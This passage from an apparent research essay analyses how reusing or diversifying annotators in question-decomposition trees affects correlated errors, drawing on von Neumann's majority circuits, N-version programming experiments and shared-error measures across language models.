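Von Neumann therefore sent each message along a bundle of many wires, all of which should carry the same signal, and added stages that reduce errors in the bundle. At each stage, every wire splits into three, the resulting wires are scrambled in a fixed pattern, and groups of three go into majority parts. If 10 per cent of the wires are wrong and the parts work perfectly, 2.8 per cent are wrong after one stage and 0.2 per cent after two. Without the scrambling, each majority part would receive three copies of the same wire, which would always agree, so 10 per cent of the wires would stay wrong.

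Scrambling places each wrong signal next to two that are probably right, and the vote then removes it. This works because every wire in the bundle carries the same message. In a question tree, neighbouring answers are mostly about different things, so a correct maintenance estimate can't correct a wrong answer about unstable ground. Several people would have to answer every question at every level to provide the same protection. Von Neumann also considered a simpler design that roughly triples the number of parts for each extra stage, and concluded that it was impractical. At that rate, four levels would multiply the work by about 81.

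Voting can't correct the last step either. A circuit is never more reliable than the part that produces its final output, and the person who answers the top question can spoil a sound set of answers. If every majority part fails 10 per cent of the time, as Hugh does, the error rate settles at about 15 per cent after many stages. If the parts fail more than one time in six, voting makes matters worse. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) extends this limit to parts with more inputs, with a limit of 23 per cent for five inputs. Software can count votes without error, but in the transit tree a person has to weigh cost against risk.

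Von Neumann assumed that the parts fail independently, although he thought dependent failures "a good deal more realistic". Evans and Schulman keep this assumption, as does Sun (2025) in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*. Scrambling the wires can separate errors that come from one bad part. But if every part makes the same mistake on a certain input, all the wires are wrong and rearranging them doesn't help.

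### A misconception that matters in ten places

Suppose 10 per cent of people hold a misconception that makes them answer ten of the questions in a tree wrongly, and everyone else answers them correctly. Three people vote on each of the ten questions. The project could use the same three people for all ten, draw three at random from a pool of ten people for each question, or find three new people for each question.

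| | Same three people | Random threes from a pool of ten | Three new people each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People needed | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Average number of wrong results per tree | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Trees with at least one wrong result | 2.8 per cent | 16 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Trees with six or more | 2.8 per cent | 0.18 per cent | About 1 in 10 million |

A fixed panel is wrong all ten times if at least two of its members hold the misconception, and right all ten times otherwise. With new people each time, each vote has a separate 2.8 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one wrong result is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or 25 per cent. Random assignment changes how the errors are grouped but not their average number, which is the same in every column.

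Shuffling people helps only when scattered errors can be outvoted or discounted at a later step. If the ten results are steps that must all be right, the argument fails in 2.8 per cent of trees with a fixed panel and in 25 per cent with new people. If the parent question is decided by the majority of the ten, its answer is almost never wrong with new people, but is still wrong in 2.8 per cent of trees with a fixed panel. If each wrong result does a fixed amount of damage, the average damage is the same either way.

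Random assignment also helps less when the pool is small. With the pool of ten, about one tree in 570 has six or more wrong results, usually because four or more of the ten people happen to hold the misconception. Random assignment can't correct for this because it doesn't change who is in the pool.

Another advantage of scattered errors is that someone may notice them. If ten answers depend on the same belief about planners' forecasts and one contradicts the other nine, a person who sees all ten has a reason to investigate. If a fixed panel gets all ten wrong in the same way, the answers are consistent and there is no contradiction to notice.

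### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Random assignment spreads a misconception around without making it rarer, so any further protection has to come from different people making different mistakes. Software engineers have relied on this in N-version programming. Several programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and a vote decides between the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap to produce.

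Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

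The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Nobody had written more than one program, so reuse of people can't explain these shared failures.

Some of the shared faults were misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults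 with others.

Voting would still have helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs fail on about 37 inputs in a million, so a majority vote would fail 19 times less often than a single program. If failures were independent, it would fail more than 600 times less often. The correlation between two programs' failures on the same input works out at only 0.018, far below most of the values measured or estimated for human judges. But as with Christiano's vote, even a very small correlation accounts for most of the majority's failures when individual failures are this rare.

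Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out a theory of such coincident errors. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average over all inputs is

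E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

As with copies of Hugh, joint failures are more frequent than the independent rate of (E[θ])² whenever some inputs are harder than others. But here θ describes the whole population of programmers instead of one person, so replacing Hugh with strangers removes only what is peculiar to him and leaves Var(θ). In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the standard deviation of θ was about five times its mean, because most inputs were easy for everyone and a few were hard for many.

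Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the theory to programmers who use deliberately different methods, A and B. An input may be hard for one method and easy for the other, so each has its own θ, and the probability that both programs fail is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

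Suppose half the questions in a tree are about construction and half are about finance. Engineers are wrong on 2 per cent of the construction questions and 18 per cent of the financial ones, and accountants have the reverse error rates. Everyone is wrong on 10 per cent of the questions overall, so two people with independent errors would both be wrong on 1 per cent. Two engineers are both wrong on 1.64 per cent, while an engineer and an accountant are both wrong on only 0.36 per cent.

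A mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, where θ_A and θ_B are the two groups' error rates on a question. But it can fail together more often than the better unmixed pair. If engineers are wrong 5 per cent of the time on every question and accountants 20 per cent, an engineer and an accountant are both wrong 1 per cent of the time, while two engineers are both wrong only 0.25 per cent of the time.

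Small differences between people are probably not enough to prevent correlated errors. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the software development environment would do little to reduce the faults behind correlated failures. This suggests that hiring annotators in a second city matters less than hiring annotators who would approach the question differently.

### Less correlation or fewer errors

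A more varied pool may also be a less accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects. If two judges are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors on the same question have correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose Hugh and Ines are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They are then both wrong on 3.7 per cent of questions. If an outsider replaces Ines, and the outsider's errors have a correlation of only 0.15 with Hugh's but the outsider is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the new pair are both wrong on 3.8 per cent of questions, so the replacement doesn't reduce shared errors.

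Gorbett and colleagues observed something similar when pairs of language models judged whether claims were true. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read the judgments from the models' internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

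A checker of a wholly different kind may do better than another person. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, discuss the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One contains about 100,000 lines of software and will sometimes fail. The other is so simple that it may have no design faults at all. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given occasion, and p_B the probability that the simple one has any fault. Whether a fault exists doesn't depend on the occasion, so for known p_A and p_B, both fail with probability at most

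p_A × p_B,

however much harder some occasions are than others.

In the transit tree, a program could flag every cost estimate that assumes no overrun. If the panel makes this mistake on 2.8 per cent of questions, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the program would ever miss it, at most 0.14 per cent of answers contain the mistake and go unflagged. The argument needs a check that could be flawless for a certain kind of error, and few questions in a tree allow one. Littlewood and Rushby add that people's beliefs about these two probabilities may depend on each other.

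### Rules for assigning people

A project with a fixed group of annotators can still choose who answers what. The table lists four practical rules.

| Rule | Mainly reduces | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers two questions on the same path from the top to a leaf | Errors that people miss in their own work | Stable errors in sibling answers |
| Nobody answers more than a set number of questions per tree | Stable errors in averages and votes | Errors that the whole pool shares |
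| Each person's answers come from separate sessions | Carry-over | Stable errors |
| Recruits have different training | Errors typical of one profession | Population-wide errors |

The path rule needs the fewest people, only as many as the tree has levels. Forbidding one person to answer both a parent and its child is not enough, because two people could alternate. Hugh could write an answer, Ines could check it, Hugh could check it again and Ines could check it once more. With the miss rates from the worked example (30 per cent for a fresh checker and 90 per cent for a repeat), 2.4 per cent of answers would be wrong, nine times as many as with three fresh checkers. Random assignment also allows repeats. If one writer and three checkers are picked at random from a pool of ten, somebody appears more than once on half of all paths.

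Lowering the limit on answers per person soon brings diminishing returns. Among the 60 cost estimates, suppose the correlation is 0.1 between two estimates by the same person and 0.02 between estimates by different people. Three people then supply the equivalent of 16 independent judgments, 12 people supply 24, and 60 people supply only 28. A limit of five estimates per person, which requires 12 people, therefore achieves most of the possible gain. The limit should allow exceptions. When the parent subtracts one design's cost from the other's, the same people should estimate both so that their leans cancel.

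Having the same person answer subquestions in separate sessions removes only the part of the error correlation that fades with time. In the casino contests, much of the correlation between one person's guesses remained even after several weeks. Spreading a tree of subquestions over weeks also delays the final answer.

Of the four rules, only different training can reduce errors shared across the existing pool. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) cites a review of labelling studies in which experts agreed among themselves about as well as non-experts did, while mixed groups agreed less. Training therefore seems to change how people judge. But lower agreement doesn't show that the two groups' errors offset each other, because one group may be wrong more often.

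The number of possible answers also affects how often errors agree. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, point out that when an output can only be yes or no, all wrong outputs agree. If a question instead has three equally tempting wrong answers, and three people are each wrong 10 per cent of the time independently, a wrong majority occurs only 1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for a yes-or-no question. All three people disagree in another 1.8 per cent of cases, which the parent can see. Much of this benefit disappears if a misconception leads people to the same wrong answer. McAllister and colleagues similarly note that highly visible software faults reduce the effective number of outputs.

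### What it costs to teach more people

All these rules favour a larger pool, but each new member has to learn the job. Gandhi and Strubell study how to divide labelling tasks among people and models of different ability. For a human annotator, they count the time a teacher spends preparing examples or instructions and the time the learner spends reading them. Splitting a task also makes people read the same background repeatedly, and errors in early subtasks carry over into later ones. They therefore recommend giving the strongest annotator the step that identifies what the later steps will be about. In a question tree, this would favour letting one skilled person do much of the splitting, which would concentrate that person's errors near the top.

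A short calculation shows how to balance teaching against reuse where the parent averages. Let each person need T minutes of training and background reading for a tree, and a minutes for each answer. Let ρ be the correlation between errors in two estimates by the same person and γ the correlation for different people. If everyone is equally accurate after training, the number of answers per person that gives the most accurate average for a given budget is

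m = √[(T/a) × (1 − ρ)/(ρ − γ)].

If training takes four hours, each answer takes ten minutes, ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each person should answer about 16 questions. The worked example, in which three people make 20 estimates each, is close to this. But if all the leaves trigger the same misconceptions and ρ is 0.65, each person should answer only about four. Three people making 20 estimates each would then take 22 person-hours and give the equivalent of 4.2 independent judgments. With five people making four estimates each, the total would be 6.1 for 23 person-hours, although they would produce only 20 estimates instead of 60.

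When people can reuse their training across trees, each tree requires less of it. If the same group works on ten trees and needs little new background for each, T falls to roughly a tenth, and the best number of answers per person in each tree falls by a factor of about three. A large, stable group whose members each answer a few questions in many trees could keep most of the benefits of practice while limiting how often the same person answers within one tree.

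### Measuring shared errors with known answers

The right pool size and limits depend on ρ and γ, so a project would benefit from measuring both parameters. They are hard to estimate from ordinary work. If Hugh answers all the tunnel questions and Ines answers all the permit questions, nobody can tell whether Hugh is a poor judge or tunnels are a hard subject. Knight and Leveson avoided this problem by running every program on the same inputs.

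Annotators can do the equivalent by all answering the same test questions, mixed into their normal work, for which the project already knows the answers. This is a crossed design. Each person's error on a question is the sum of the average error, a part common to everyone who answers that question, with variance D, and the person's level, pattern and occasion noise, with variances L, P and O as before. After subtracting the average error, the project can estimate the variances by multiplying pairs of errors and averaging the products:

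| Pair of errors | Average product |
|---|---|
| Two people, same question | D |
| One person, two different questions | L |
| One person, same question weeks apart | D + L + P |

Dividing each product by the total variance, D + L + P + O, turns it into a correlation. If L or P is large, adding people will help. If D is large, the added people will mostly repeat the others' mistakes, so the project should look for people with different training or ask the question differently. The calculation leaves out the average error, which needs separate attention because everyone shares it on every question.

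If 20 people answer 30 questions and each answer takes ten minutes, the test takes 100 hours of work. Having everyone repeat ten questions later adds about 33 hours. Adding questions generally improves the estimate of D more than adding people, because a single very hard question can account for many of the joint errors. The questions should also resemble the tree's leaves, because people whose errors on general knowledge are nearly independent may still share a belief about planners' forecasts.

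### A lower limit without known answers

Nobody has the answers to most questions that amplification is meant for. Without them, comparing annotators reveals L and P but not D, because an error that everyone makes looks the same as the truth. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. They pair each claim with its complement, so that exactly one is true, and ask two judges about each claim separately. A judge who accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and researchers can detect this without knowing which claim is false.

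Suppose two judges consider 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions prove a shared error rate of at least 6 per cent, a minimum that Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor. The actual rate is 10 per cent. In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks like a correct judgment to anyone who doesn't have the answers.

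They tested the method on 15 language models and four sets of claims. The models tended to answer yes too often, which inflates the number of contradictions, so the researchers adjusted for this. On three of the sets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the floor was 2 to 11 per cent. The floor accounted for 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the set.

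Gorbett and colleagues did not test people, who would be harder to test. A person who sees "the tunnel will exceed its forecast by more than a fifth" soon after "the tunnel will exceed its forecast by a fifth or less" will notice the connection and answer consistently. The two claims would therefore have to appear weeks apart, and the person might have good reasons to change their view in the meantime.

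The method would probably work best on a general tendency to believe whatever one reads. Judges in Ought's last experiment had this tendency, and pairs of opposite claims could have revealed part of it without an expert's opinion. The method would work badly on Hugh's trust in forecasts. He would reject the claim that an overrun will be large and accept the claim that it will be small, and Ines would do the same if she shared his belief. Their answers would be consistent but wrong, so the floor would be zero.

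### Testing reuse directly

Gandhi and Strubell's model of annotation costs does not vary how often one person returns within a task, and neither Ought nor Wu and colleagues compared trees that reused people more with trees that reused them less. A direct test would give the same trees to one group in which the same three people vote on every question in a tree, and to another in which new people vote on each question. Each tree would contain ten questions that depend on one common misconception, with a different misconception for each tree, and the researchers would know the correct answers.

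If 10 per cent of people held each misconception, 60 trees per group would be enough to show a difference. Each group would give 1,800 answers to the critical questions, and about two trees with fixed panels and 15 with new people should have at least one wrong result. A crossed design could provide a first estimate more cheaply, because researchers can assemble its answers into simulated panels of either kind. But people who answer test questions in isolation carry nothing over from other parts of a tree, so only the full experiment could include that effect. The researchers would also have to record how errors cluster within each tree. Average accuracy per question would be about the same in both groups unless carry-over changed it, so anyone who compared only the averages could wrongly conclude that reuse makes no difference.
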